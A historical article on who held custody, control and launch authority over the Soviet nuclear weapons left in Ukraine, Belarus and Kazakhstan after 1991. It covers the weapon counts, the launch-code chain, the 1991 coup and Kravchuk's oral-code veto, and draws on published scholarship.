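# Custody of Soviet nuclear weapons in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan after 1991

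## The arsenal left outside Russia and the kinds of control over it

When the Soviet Union ended in December 1991, part of its nuclear arsenal was in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The three new states could guard the weapons but not launch them, because the authority to order a launch stayed in Moscow. The last strategic warheads left Kazakhstan in April 1995, Ukraine in June 1996 and Belarus in November 1996, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance*. In the years between, the governments involved argued over who commanded the weapons, who owned them, and what a state should get for giving them up.

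Mariana Budjeryn, a political scientist who has worked in the archives of the three republics, points out in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (2022) that the weapons were in place before the states existed. A government normally debates whether it wants nuclear weapons and then spends years acquiring them, but these new governments had to work out what they had inherited.

### The end of the Soviet Union

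In the summer of 1991 Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, was trying to hold the republics together under a new union treaty. On 19 August a group of military and security chiefs tried to remove him and declared a state of emergency. Their coup failed within three days, wrecked the union it was meant to save, and made people ask who held the nuclear weapons. Budjeryn's doctoral dissertation recounts reports that the plotters had taken the briefcase through which Gorbachev could authorise a strike, and that General Yuriy Maksimov, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, had lowered the alert of all intercontinental missiles, apparently to prevent a launch.

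Ukraine's parliament, the Verkhovna Rada, declared independence on 24 August. Budjeryn notes in *Looking Back* that the parliament's next measure placed every military unit on Ukrainian soil under its own authority, including some that operated nuclear missiles. On 1 December Ukrainians voted overwhelmingly for independence. A week later Boris Yeltsin of Russia, Leonid Kravchuk of Ukraine and Stanislau Shushkevich of Belarus met at a government compound in the Belavezha Forest and signed an agreement declaring that the Soviet Union had ceased to exist.

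They replaced it with the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a loose association that some members hoped would become a new union and others regarded as a way to manage the breakup. Kazakhstan, whose president Nursultan Nazarbaev had wanted the old union to survive, was the last republic to declare independence, on 16 December. It joined the Commonwealth with seven others at Almaty on 21 December. Gorbachev resigned on 25 December and handed the nuclear briefcase to Yeltsin (PONARS Eurasia, *Denuclearization Again*).

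The Commonwealth's members agreed to keep the strategic nuclear forces under a joint command headed by Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, the last Soviet minister of defence. Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan preferred a single army for the whole former union, but Ukraine wanted its own and treated the joint command as a stopgap.

### What the two treaties required

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, was one of two Soviet-era agreements that framed the dispute. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which in practice means the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Any other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and must promise not to build nuclear weapons or accept them, or control over them, from anyone. It must also open its nuclear material to international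 inspection. The nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer weapons or control over them, and all members agree to negotiate towards disarmament.

Under the NPT's cut-off date, no new state could qualify as a nuclear-weapon state. The Soviet Union had qualified with a test in 1949, and although that test took place at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, the status passed to Russia along with the Soviet UN seat. The treaty does, however, leave room for a state to host another state's weapons. The United States has long kept bombs in allied countries that belong to the NPT as non-nuclear states, and Budjeryn notes that Russian-controlled missiles could have stayed in Kazakhstan on the same basis. Much therefore depended on what counted as "control". Budjeryn's later article *Structure amid change* argues that the categories of the NPT and of arms control limited which options governments could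 regard as plausible and legitimate.

Gorbachev and the American president, George H. W. Bush, signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) on 31 July 1991, after nine years of negotiation. Each side had roughly 10,000 deployed strategic warheads and agreed to reduce them within seven years to no more than 6,000, carried on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers. The limits applied to missiles, bombers and launchers because inspectors can verify these more easily than warheads. Each type of missile or bomber counted as a fixed number of warheads, whatever it actually carried. The Soviet Union broke up before either country had ratified the treaty, leaving many of the missiles due for inspection in states that had not signed it and could turn the inspectors away.

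### What stood where

The two governments had exchanged lists of their strategic missiles and bombers, with locations, to make verification possible. As a result, the number of missiles outside Russia is known reliably, the number of warheads less so, and the number of short-range weapons is little more than an estimate.

*The Soviet Nuclear Archipelago*, an inventory Robert Norris compiled for the Natural Resources Defense Council in early 1992, put the operational arsenal at about 27,000 weapons. About 12,000 were strategic weapons, the long-range kind built to strike the United States. The other 15,000 were mostly tactical weapons for use on a battlefield or at sea: artillery shells, mines, short-range missiles, bombs and naval weapons. Russia held 77 per cent of the total. The table shows the weapons in the other three republics.

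| | Long-range missiles | Warheads on them | Heavy bombers | Cruise missiles for the bombers | Strategic warheads in all | Tactical weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 130 SS-19, 46 SS-24 | 1,240 | 44 | about 600 (estimates run from 588 to over 1,000) | about 1,900 | 2,275 to 4,200 |
| Kazakhstan | 104 SS-18 | 1,040 | 40 | 370 | 1,410 | none by January 1992 |
| Belarus | 81 SS-25 | 81 | none | none | 81 | 725 to over 1,000 |

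De Andreis and Calogero (1995) write in *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that Ukraine and Kazakhstan would each have had a larger nuclear arsenal than China, France and Britain combined.

The 130 SS-19 missiles in Ukraine carried six warheads each (780) and the 46 SS-24s carried ten each (460), for a total of 1,240. The number of bomber weapons is less certain. These were cruise missiles, small pilotless aircraft with one nuclear warhead each, which a bomber releases far from its target. In her dissertation, Budjeryn counts 588 of them in Ukraine, which gives a minimum of 1,828 strategic warheads. Rounding the cruise missiles to 600 gives 1,840. The Arms Control Association and the Nuclear Threat Initiative both give 1,900, the figure that most accounts repeat, although another Arms Control Association page, *Ukraine Eliminates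 Last of Its Strategic Bombers*, gives 2,000.

Part of the spread comes from counting different things. Under START's counting rules, Ukraine had 1,568 strategic warheads in September 1990, according to De Andreis and Calogero. Of these, 1,240 were on missiles, which left only 328 for the bombers, because the treaty deliberately undercounted what bombers could carry. In Kazakhstan, the treaty total of 1,360 included 320 bomber warheads, eight for each of the 40 bombers, but the base actually held 370 cruise missiles. For late 1994, De Andreis and Calogero list the bombers in Ukraine with 6, 12 or 16 missiles each, depending on the model, for a total of 494. That total is what the aircraft could carry, and a base may store more missiles than that.

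Sources differ even on the number of bombers in Ukraine. Norris counts 33, and therefore about 1,750 strategic warheads, while later accounts give 44 bombers. Six more Tu-160s, the newest Soviet bomber, arrived during the second half of 1991, which explains part of the difference.

The high estimates are based on later counts of missiles. The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Scraps Last Tu-160 Bombers* reports that Ukraine gave Russia 581 missiles to reduce its gas debts and sought American help in scrapping another 487, for a total of 1,068. (The Federation of American Scientists rounds the missiles in the gas deal to 600, which is easily mistaken for the whole 1991 stock.) If all 1,068 had had nuclear warheads at independence, Ukraine would have had 2,308 strategic warheads. But the missiles were counted after the warheads had gone to Russia, so the counts do not establish how many warheads there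 had been. "About 1,900" is a fair working figure, though the true number could be further above it than below it.

Belarus had the smallest strategic force of the three, and the only one that was road-mobile. Its SS-25 missiles each carried a single warhead and were mounted on large wheeled launchers. Missiles were still arriving, and the count rose from 54 in START's lists to 72 in Norris's count in early 1992, and finally to 81.

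No exchange of lists covered the tactical weapons, and the army was already moving them to Russia while outsiders tried to count them. Norris's table implies that Ukraine had 2,275 in January 1992. Budjeryn's dissertation gives 2,633 for September 1991, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative gives a range of 2,650 to 4,200 at independence. For Belarus, Norris's figures imply 725, while Budjeryn gives more than 1,000 in the dissertation and more than 100 in a 2022 article. According to Russian officials, Kazakhstan had none left by January 1992, and it is unclear how many it ever had.

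### From the fence to the launch order

An inventory does not show what anyone could do with the weapons. Bruce Blair (1992), an American specialist in nuclear command, distinguished two dangers in the Soviet break-up. The successor states might dispute custody, possibly violently, or operational control might decay, whichever state or states ended up with the weapons. Custody and control each consist of several powers, and different people held these powers in 1992.

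In January 1992, a single SS-19 missile in its silo near Pervomaysk, in southern Ukraine, carried six warheads. It belonged to the 43rd Missile Army, which was headquartered at Vinnytsia and operated the intercontinental missiles in Ukraine.

*Physical custody* means guarding and storing a weapon, and being able to move it or deny others access to it. From the start, this custody was divided between the troops at the sites and the state around them. The troops had day-to-day custody. They were formally under oath to Moscow, and their superior was the Commonwealth's joint command. But the sites they guarded in Ukraine were on that state's territory, so it could refuse entry to inspectors, and Budjeryn observes that it could prevent or complicate any attempt to remove the missiles. De Andreis and Calogero add that the leaders of all three republics had the physical means to impede a launch,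 even if only by parking a truck on the roof of the silo.

*Administrative control* means paying, feeding, promoting and disciplining the missile troops and maintaining the missiles. It does not include the power to order a launch. In January 1992 the joint command exercised this control, and Kyiv did not claim it until that spring. By 1994, De Andreis and Calogero report, the Ukrainian defence ministry was paying the missile troops, and many of them had sworn allegiance to Ukraine. Ukraine's claim was weakest on maintenance, because under the Soviet system the factory that built a missile supplied its parts and serviced it throughout its warranty of seven to ten years, and the factory that built the SS-19 was in Russia.

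*Operational control* is command over three things: what a missile is aimed at, how fast it must be ready, and the equipment that would carry a launch order to it. This control was centralized in Moscow. Budjeryn writes that the Soviet Union had built its strategic forces as one system, with chains of command and long underground cables leading directly there. Decisions about readiness also came from Moscow. According to Norris, Russian officials indicated in early 1992 that the strategic weapons outside Russia were off alert or back in garrison. General Maksimov's reported action during the coup was also an exercise of operational control. He could lower the readiness of every intercontinental missile in the country, but that power did not give him the right to fire one.

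*Launch authority* is the recognised power, backed by codes, to order the use of nuclear weapons. Yeltsin and Shaposhnikov held it for the missile at Pervomaysk. The Commonwealth's agreements promised the presidents of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan a say in the decision, but nobody gave them codes. Recognition mattered as well as the hardware. According to a US Defense Threat Reduction Agency history quoted by the Cato Institute, "no one denied" that the authority to launch the forces in Ukraine remained in Moscow.

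Engineers and officers who design command systems use another pair of terms, which divide control differently from these four. *Positive control* is the ability to make a weapon fire when the proper authority orders it, and *negative control* is the ability to keep it from firing otherwise. De Andreis and Calogero explain why the two conflict. Storing a warhead apart from its missile makes an accident or theft less likely to lead to an explosion, but it also slows the response to a legitimate order. Soviet designers favoured negative control. They kept most of their forces at lower readiness than the Americans did, and fitted strategic weapons with coded locks, which Americans call permissive action links, so that a crew could not launch without codes from higher command.

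Operational control is better kept separate from positive control, although De Andreis and Calogero treat the terms as near synonyms. An officer who retargets a missile or takes it off alert exercises operational control without firing anything. In January 1992, Moscow held both kinds of control over the silo at Pervomaysk, as well as the codes on which negative control depended.

The truck on the silo roof would obstruct a launch even if Moscow had properly ordered it. Ukraine could therefore defeat Moscow's positive control with access to the silo and no code, but it would not gain positive control of its own. The truck is not a form of negative control either, because negative control guards against launches that nobody with authority has ordered.

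## How a launch order was authorised and reached the missiles

The missile at Pervomaysk needed two kinds of code to launch. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019), which compares the nine nuclear-armed states, calls them authenticating and enabling codes. An authenticating code certifies that whoever gives the order has the legal right to give it. An enabling code unlocks the missile or the warhead. Writers on the Soviet system usually call the first kind *authorising* codes, because they carry the political leader's permission. *Whose Nuclear Button?* (The Moscow Times, 1992) compares authorising and enabling to owning a thing and having possession of it.

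Lewis and Tertrais observe that in most nuclear-armed states the people with the right to order a launch rank far above those able to carry it out. Soviet designers also gave higher command control over part of the ability to launch. De Andreis and Calogero report that American submarine crews had their enabling codes on board and needed only an authorisation, while Soviet crews, at sea or in the silos, had to wait for higher command to send both the codes and the authorisation.

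### From the warning to the silo

Most published information about the launch chain comes from a handful of people. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book edited by the Russian arms analyst Pavel Podvig, says in a note that there is "almost no information" about the system. The chapter's description relies mainly on Bruce Blair, who had interviewed former officers of the Soviet missile forces, and on Valery Yarynich, a Russian specialist in nuclear command. De Andreis and Calogero also draw heavily on Blair. Accounts that agree may therefore be repeating the same few interviews.

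According to the 2001 chapter, the chain would normally begin with satellites detecting missile launches and radars confirming them. The early-warning centre would then send a "missile attack" signal to the air defence command and to the central command post of the General Staff, which ran the armed forces from Moscow. Duty officers there would judge whether to believe the signal. If there were enough indications of an attack, it might go to the top leadership automatically.

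The duty officer at the General Staff would then set up a conference call among the political and military leaders (Podvig, 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*). The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each had a portable terminal, code-named Cheget, in a briefcase. The terminals were part of the Kazbek command network, which came into service in the early 1980s to deal with a surprise attack. De Andreis and Calogero explain that in a slower crisis the leaders would already have moved to a command post that could issue the permission codes itself, so nobody would have needed the briefcases.

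If the leaders agreed to act, they would first send what Podvig calls a preliminary command. This command connected the links so that the equipment could carry a launch order, which was physically impossible in peacetime. Because it was not itself an order to fire, Podvig thinks the leaders might have sent it fairly readily. De Andreis and Calogero describe a permission code at this point. The president and the defence minister each supplied half, an electronic device checked and joined the halves, and the chief of the General Staff added his own part. The combined code went to the commanders of the forces that were to fire. These accounts are hard to match step by step because Podvig's "preliminary command" covers two commands that Yarynich treats separately.

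The General Staff issued the launch order, which contained a code to prove it was genuine, a code for the chosen plan of attack, and the release codes. An order for a missile in Ukraine normally went through the central command post of the rocket forces, the headquarters of the 43rd Missile Army at Vinnytsia, the division and the regiment before reaching the launch crew. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) places the central command post in a bunker 30 metres underground at Vlasikha, outside Moscow.

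Each crew was responsible for ten missiles and could fire none of them until it received the preliminary command and the unlocking codes, according to a description by Blair that De Andreis and Calogero quote. A crew that repeatedly entered wrong codes was locked out. De Andreis and Calogero say that a launch took at least three people in the control centre, but Blair's 1992 article *Break-Up of the U.S.S.R.* describes a two-man crew. In either case, one person could hold up the launch by refusing to take part. An attempt to fire without orders would automatically alert a central post near Moscow, from which officers could deactivate the missiles. A Soviet official told Podvig that the designers had wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

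Podvig reports that in the mid-1970s a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the rocket forces. Only one obeyed, and the officers at all the others recognised the order as a mistake. Because this was an alert and not a launch order, it is weak evidence of what the same officers would have done if they had received valid release codes.

Accounts also differ on when the leaders would have given the final order. According to the 2001 chapter, the main Soviet plan was to launch while the enemy's missiles were still in the air, and the system would not release a launch order until it received the warning signal. To strike first, the president and the defence minister would have had to tell officers to generate that signal manually, so the president could not start a war alone. According to Podvig's 2025 paper, the leaders would have sent the preliminary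 command and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before giving the final order. Podvig's account is probably more reliable because he could use a book that Yarynich published in 2003.

### Bombers and tactical weapons

In a silo the warhead sat on the missile, and the missile crew had custody of both. For bombers and tactical weapons, the defence ministry's 12th Main Directorate kept the warheads in separate depots under its own guards. Podvig finds no indication that Soviet bombers ever flew a patrol with nuclear weapons on board. To use a weapon held in a depot, the leadership would have had to reach both the directorate, whose staff would bring out and load the warheads, and the unit that would fire them. Blair counts these separate chains of command among the main Soviet safeguards. He writes that electronic locks on missiles standing ready to fire served the same purpose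 as the custodians at the depots.

The depots mattered all the more because the locks on these weapons were worse, though it is unclear by how much. Blair writes that all strategic weapons and most tactical ones needed codes from higher authority, but also that cruise missiles and most tactical weapons lacked sufficient protection from permissive action links. These statements are consistent if he means that the weapons had some protection but not enough, since he explains that their main safeguard was on the container or launcher, not on the weapon itself. De Andreis and Calogero believed that the locks covered every category of strategic weapon. For tactical weapons, they cite a Russian source who wrote that old warheads had unreliable mechanical devices or none.

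Ukraine had both kinds of poorly locked weapon. It had several thousand tactical warheads at the start, and about 600 cruise missiles for its bombers, a class of weapon that Blair thought had the poorest technical safeguards in the strategic forces. None of these writers counts locks by type, so the published record does not show how many of the warheads in Ukrainian depots had locks.

Even a warhead without a lock had other safeguards against use. Soviet spokesmen indicated that at least some weapons contained sensors that prevented detonation until the weapon had experienced the conditions of its intended flight, such as free fall or a change in air pressure. The depots also had minefields, fences and armed troops. But Blair thought that every technical barrier could only gain time and would eventually fail if the military units around it fell apart. He wanted the governments to retire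 and dismantle any weapon that they could not fit with a modern lock.

### Who could launch without whom

Blair believes the military had the means to launch because the General Staff held the codes that unlocked the strategic weapons. He writes that it would release them to the units in the field when the defence minister, acting on the president's direction, told it to. The president could authorise the codes' use but did not have them. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), in *Strategic Command and Control*, goes further and states that the General Staff could start a missile attack with or without the politicians' permission. An unnamed Western analyst told The Moscow Times much the same in 1992. The newspaper also quoted Alexei Arbatov, a Russian arms control expert, who thought the president was little more than "a well-trained monkey" who sees a signal and pulls a lever.

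Blair's article also states that no single person or organisation could physically send the whole series of codes, except in certain extreme wartime conditions, so he is not claiming that the generals could fire whenever they liked. He writes that Soviet designers imposed stricter checks at higher levels of command because they reasoned that a rogue leadership could cause an apocalypse, rather than the disaster a rogue local commander might cause.

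The 2001 chapter outlines the wartime exception. The procedure was meant to let a command centre launch with its own codes only if its equipment confirmed that contact with the president had been lost, if sensors had recorded nuclear explosions on national territory, and if the president had authorised this kind of retaliation beforehand.

Whether the General Staff could have launched without permission depends on what the permission code did to the equipment. If the machinery would not release the unlocking codes until the permission code arrived, the General Staff could not use them alone, but if the permission code was just a message to officers to go ahead, only discipline kept them from acting without it. Published accounts do not settle this, and they disagree on how many people had to take part.

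| Account | Whose agreement a launch needed | Could the military launch without the president? |
|---|---|---|
| Blair | President, defence minister, chief of the General Staff and commanders of the nuclear forces | Only in extreme wartime conditions |
| De Andreis and Calogero | President, defence minister and chief of the General Staff | Not through the briefcases |
| Ryabikhin, on Russia in 2019 | Any two of the three briefcase holders | Yes, if the other two agreed |
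| FAS, on Russia in the 1990s | Any one of the three | Yes |

Podvig writes that there is no reliable information on exactly who had to join the conference call, but considers it almost certain that the Soviet leader could not order a launch alone.

### The briefcase during the coup

The coup of August 1991 separated the president from the nuclear forces for more than three days. Nine General Staff officers had gone with Gorbachev to his holiday residence at Foros, in Crimea, to operate his nuclear briefcase. They kept watch three at a time in a guesthouse about a hundred metres from his house. Tsypkin (2004), in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, translates the testimony some of them gave to prosecutors investigating the plot.

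At 16:32 on 18 August their equipment showed that its lines were dead. General Valentin Varennikov, one of the plotters, told the watch commander that this was how it should be and would last 24 hours. The KGB, the Soviet security service, ran the president's communications and guarded his gates, so it could isolate him without touching the briefcase.

Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who headed the General Staff division responsible for the president's link to the nuclear forces, heard about the failure in Moscow shortly after 17:00. The next morning a duty officer told him that a rockslide had damaged the cable. Boldyrev had by then heard about the coup on the radio and understood that the rockslide was a cover story. His superior ordered him to bring the terminal and its officers back. The officers left the residence by 14:00 and flew to Moscow that evening in the president's aircraft, after erasing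 the terminal's memory. Early reports that the plotters had taken the briefcase were therefore roughly right, but the terminal was unusable by the time it reached Moscow.

Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister, was one of the coup plotters. It is less clear whether Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, supported them. Tsypkin counts him as a supporter. The Los Angeles Times' *Crisis in the Kremlin* (1991) did too, but the newspaper corrected this the next day because his support had not been established. In the same article, Roald Sagdeyev, a former head of the Soviet space programme, feared that the plotters had all the codes, since the chief of staff could launch by combining the president's set with the defence minister's.

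Later evidence is more reassuring. Tsypkin writes that well-informed sources suggest the commanders of the rocket forces, the navy and the air force agreed to stop the plotters from giving orders to the strategic forces. Operators in Moscow then switched off the two remaining briefcases. Tsypkin found no evidence that anyone gave one to Gennady Yanaev, the vice-president whom the plotters had put in Gorbachev's place. Moiseyev gave an Italian newspaper a different account, saying that he had personally changed the codes, made all three briefcases useless and kept complete control of the arsenal. De Andreis and Calogero mention the possibility that Moiseyev had access for a day or two to all three briefcases, which the system had divided among three people.

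The prosecutor, Valentin Stepankov, concluded that the generals and the KGB had been in control all along. Events partly support him, since officers and security men disconnected the president, emptied his terminal and disabled the other two, and no politician could prevent it. Nobody tried to launch missiles, so it is unclear whether the General Staff could have done so. Boldyrev testified that disconnecting the president's terminal disabled the entire command system of the strategic forces. Yuri Maslyukov, who supervised the Soviet defence industry, said that the General Staff could still have retaliated without the president. Both may have been right, if Boldyrev meant the Kazbek terminals and Maslyukov meant the command posts that had their own permission codes. That would also explain why Boldyrev, according to The Moscow Times, went home as usual that evening.

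The coup is good evidence that the president's briefcase did not control the arsenal. The evidence for the stronger claim, that the General Staff could launch without him, is Maslyukov's word and what Blair learned from former officers.

### One network across four states

Four months later the same network crossed three new international borders. The Jamestown Foundation's *Do the Russians Know Where Their Nuclear Weapons Are* notes that Yeltsin was the only leader of the new states who had a briefcase. Ukraine had the lower part of the chain: the army headquarters at Vinnytsia, the crews and the silos. Cables ran from the missile fields to Russia, where the central command posts were and the General Staff issued the codes. Splitting the network at the border would have left Ukraine with 176 missiles and nobody in the country able to send a launch order.

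In 1992 Kravchuk gained a means of cutting communications at the Vinnytsia headquarters, which Ukraine could use to try to interrupt launch orders, but Blair notes that Moscow could bypass that headquarters in an emergency. Moscow could reportedly bypass the crews as well. During the coup, Blair told the Los Angeles Times that Soviet designers had become so fond of automation in the early 1980s that the top leadership could fire missiles from their silos by remote command. FAS places the command centres with this ability around Moscow and at alternative sites including Chekhov and Penza.

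A reserve channel called Perimeter would carry the order if war had destroyed the ordinary lines. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes special rockets that would fly over the missile fields and transmit the launch order and codes for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos could then launch without any action by the regimental command post. The original design would have launched the command rockets automatically unless an order stopped them, but the leadership rejected it, and a person still had to give the order.

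If remote launch worked as described, the loyalty of the crews in Ukraine mattered less than it seemed, because Moscow could send the order straight to the silo even if an officer who had sworn allegiance to Kyiv refused to turn his key. To stop the launch, someone would have had to obstruct the missile physically.

It is uncertain whether the General Staff could routinely send launch orders directly to the launchers in 1991. The claim that it could comes largely from Blair, and these accounts do not specify which of the missiles in Ukraine it covered. Ryabikhin, writing in 2019, lists direct orders to launchers as a feature of a new command system then being introduced, which would be odd if the capability had already been routine in 1991. Perimeter is better attested, since a commander of the Russian rocket forces confirmed in 2011 that it existed and was still on duty, although its capabilities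 remain secret.

The new borders also weakened Russia's ability to detect an attack. At least eight Soviet early-warning radar installations were in five other republics, and Blair reports that the new governments had shut down several important ones by the autumn of 1992. The General Staff could still send a launch order to Pervomaysk, but it had fewer radars to check whether an attack was under way.

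## Joint command and the Ukrainian president's veto

The officers who could send a launch order to Pervomaysk worked in Russia. In the last days of 1991, however, Yeltsin signed two agreements that allowed him to use nuclear weapons only with the consent of the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Leonid Kravchuk, the Ukrainian president, then tried to ensure that this promise would be kept in a crisis.

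### What the leaders signed

At Belavezha on 8 December, the three founders of the Commonwealth promised common control of nuclear weapons and left the procedure to "a special agreement". On 21 December, at Almaty, the four states with strategic weapons on their soil signed an Agreement on Joint Measures with Respect to Nuclear Weapons. The Council of Europe's *Agreements establishing the Commonwealth of Independent States* (1994) contains the English text. On 30 December, in Minsk, all eleven members of the Commonwealth signed an Agreement on Strategic Forces.

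| | Almaty, 21 December 1991 | Minsk, 30 December 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on nuclear use | President of Russia | President of Russia |
| Who has to agree | Leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan | Leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan |
| Who is only consulted | Nobody | Leaders of the other seven members |
| Tactical weapons | To leave all three states for depots near the dismantling plants by 1 July 1992 | Those in Ukraine to be dismantled by 1 July 1992 |
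| Strategic weapons | No date | Those in Ukraine to be dismantled by the end of 1994 |
| Entry into force | 30 days after all four states had ratified | On signature |

Under the Minsk rule, Kravchuk could veto a launch, while the president of Armenia could only expect to be consulted. Summaries often omit this distinction. *An Annotated Chronology of Post-Soviet Nuclear Disarmament 1991-1994* (Skootsky 1995) describes the rule as a decision by Russia "with the consultation of" Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The summary printed in front of the Almaty agreement leaves out the three countries' consent.

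It is less clear which weapons the veto covered. The Minsk clause applies to nuclear weapons without mentioning where they are. Read literally, it gave Kravchuk a say over missiles in Siberia and the leader of Belarus a say over missiles in Ukraine. De Andreis and Calogero assume that the three leaders could veto only the use of weapons outside Russia. Everyone probably understood it that way, since Yeltsin is unlikely to have agreed to give Belarus a veto over Russian submarines.

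The central phrase has two English versions. In the Council of Europe's text of the Almaty Declaration, the Commonwealth's members promise "joint control" over nuclear weapons. Budjeryn (2016), in her doctoral dissertation, *The Power of the NPT*, translates it as "single control". Only "joint control" implies more than one holder, and the signatories may not have agreed on which they meant. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Won't Launch 1st Strike, 4 States Pledge*, Nazarbaev told reporters after the Almaty meeting that a separate agreement would settle what happened to Kazakhstan's strategic weapons. Marshal Shaposhnikov, whom the leaders had just put in command of the armed forces, was pleased that the strategic forces would stay under united control.

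At Almaty the four states also confirmed a Soviet pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. Under that pledge, Yeltsin could properly order a launch only in reply to a nuclear attack, when he would have the least time to telephone the other leaders for the required consent. Budjeryn puts the warning time for a surprise attack by American intercontinental missiles at about 30 minutes.

### Telephones without codes

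Yeltsin spoke to the American secretary of state, James Baker, in Moscow on 16 December, before signing either agreement. Budjeryn recounts that he assured Baker that joint control of the "button" would be impossible and that Russia would end up as the Commonwealth's only nuclear power. The leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan would get a special telephone line. Yeltsin said that they "do not understand how these things work" and would be "satisfied with having telephones".

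A telephone line connected the presidential offices in Kyiv, Minsk and Almaty with Yeltsin's in Moscow, but it had no link to the system that authorised a launch. The Ukrainian, Belarusian and Kazakh leaders also asked for what De Andreis and Calogero call a key to the weapons on their territories, but did not get one. Yeltsin and Shaposhnikov each kept a nuclear briefcase. Budjeryn thinks the third briefcase was probably with General Maksimov, who now commanded the Commonwealth's strategic forces.

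Yeltsin may also have authorized himself to bypass the telephone consultations in an emergency. In January 1992 Nazarbaev told the French foreign minister, Roland Dumas, that Yeltsin had issued a decree allowing this. Budjeryn found the claim in the Kazakh record of the conversation, but the decree itself is not available. She points out that almost any decision to use nuclear weapons would be made in an emergency. De Andreis and Calogero thought that even without a decree, the consultations would resemble those within NATO, which take place if time and circumstances permit.

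The United States had no objection to Kravchuk's veto, but it would not have accepted a set of launch codes in Kyiv. In a speech at Princeton on 12 December, Baker said that a single authority over the weapons could be based on collective decisions about their use, but that Washington opposed any additional independent command.

The joint command, like the nuclear button, was hardly joint in practice. Until May 1992 its headquarters also served as the Russian defence ministry. Louis Sell, an American diplomat who visited it soon after it was set up, told Budjeryn that it was obvious no joint force existed, and that the Commonwealth's name was a fig leaf for Russian troops stationed in other countries. Ukraine also limited its participation. In February 1992 it signed an agreement on the status of the strategic forces but excluded the clause that would have made it help pay for them, and in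 March it stayed out of the agreement on the Joint Armed Forces, which included the strategic forces. Under the new military oath, the strategic troops pledged loyalty to states rather than to the Commonwealth.

It was also unclear whom the commanders had to obey. De Andreis and Calogero ask whether Shaposhnikov and Maksimov, who held two of the three briefcases, answered to the Russian president or to the council of all the Commonwealth's heads of state. The council decided by common consent, so in theory a single member could have blocked an instruction to them. In practice, both men were Russian commanders working with Russian equipment. Budjeryn concludes that Russia exercised command and control throughout, regardless of what had been agreed.

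### The blocking button and the oral code

Kravchuk wanted to be able to stop a launch, but there is little sign that he wanted to be able to order one. In September 1991 he spoke in favour of central control of the weapons. The next month, according to Skootsky, his foreign minister, Anatoliy Zlenko, asked for "full guarantees" that nobody would use the weapons in Ukraine before they were destroyed. On 9 April 1992 the Rada claimed a right "to control the nonuse" of these weapons. A telephone link was a weak guarantee, since Yeltsin might not call, or might call and ignore Kravchuk's answer.

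Budjeryn found in *Inheriting the Bomb* that Kravchuk asked Ukrainian specialists for a "blocking button", a technical device with which he could veto a launch order, but that it proved infeasible. Steven Pifer, who worked on the negotiations with Ukraine for the US State Department in 1993 and 1994, summarises this finding in *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025), a forum on her book in the *Journal of Cold War Studies*.

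Such a device would likely have been difficult to place. Moscow could have bypassed one at the Vinnytsia headquarters, just as it could bypass the means of cutting communications there. To stop an order sent by any route, the device would probably have had to be part of the launch equipment of all 176 missiles. That equipment was part of a system Moscow still operated, and Ukrainian engineers could hardly have altered it without Russian officers knowing.

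Kravchuk was left with what Budjeryn calls a "procedural veto", a power to stop a launch that depends on people following an agreed procedure. He shared a special code with General Volodymyr Mikhtyuk, the commander of the 43rd Missile Army. If a launch order arrived from Moscow, Mikhtyuk was to carry it out only after Kravchuk gave him the code by word of mouth. Budjeryn concludes that the veto rested "entirely on the loyalty" of Mikhtyuk and his willingness to consult Kravchuk.

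Pifer remembers Ukrainian officials describing the arrangement differently. They told American diplomats that Kravchuk had to give an affirmative launch order in addition to the one from Russia's rocket forces. They seemed confident that the missiles in Ukraine would stay in their silos without his order. Budjeryn replies that the two accounts are "entirely consistent", because the affirmative order was the oral code. She still calls it procedural, because Kravchuk had no briefcase and so could not access the system that authorised launches.

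Both accounts probably describe the same procedure. In each, Mikhtyuk needs one message from Moscow and one from Kyiv. Pifer does not report anyone telling him that Kravchuk's order unlocked equipment, which would have made the accounts conflict. They still differ on how much the procedure could achieve. Budjeryn's book states that without Kyiv's code Mikhtyuk "could not carry out" Moscow's commands, which is too strong for a spoken password. A general who had received valid codes from Moscow could have disobeyed Kravchuk by passing them on without his approval, and no equipment would have prevented it.

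The oral code had one advantage over the button, which was that Kravchuk did not have to act to stop a launch. Mikhtyuk had to wait until he heard from Kravchuk, so the veto would work even if Kravchuk was asleep or the line was dead, provided that Mikhtyuk kept to the agreement. A button would have stopped a launch only if Kravchuk had learned of the order and pressed it in time.

The veto depended on the loyalty of one officer, Mikhtyuk, as Budjeryn emphasizes, but it also required the launch order to pass through him. If the General Staff could launch missiles in Ukraine by remote command, as Blair believed, Mikhtyuk might have been loyal to Kyiv and still never have received an order to refuse. That makes the veto weaker than either participant in the exchange suggests.

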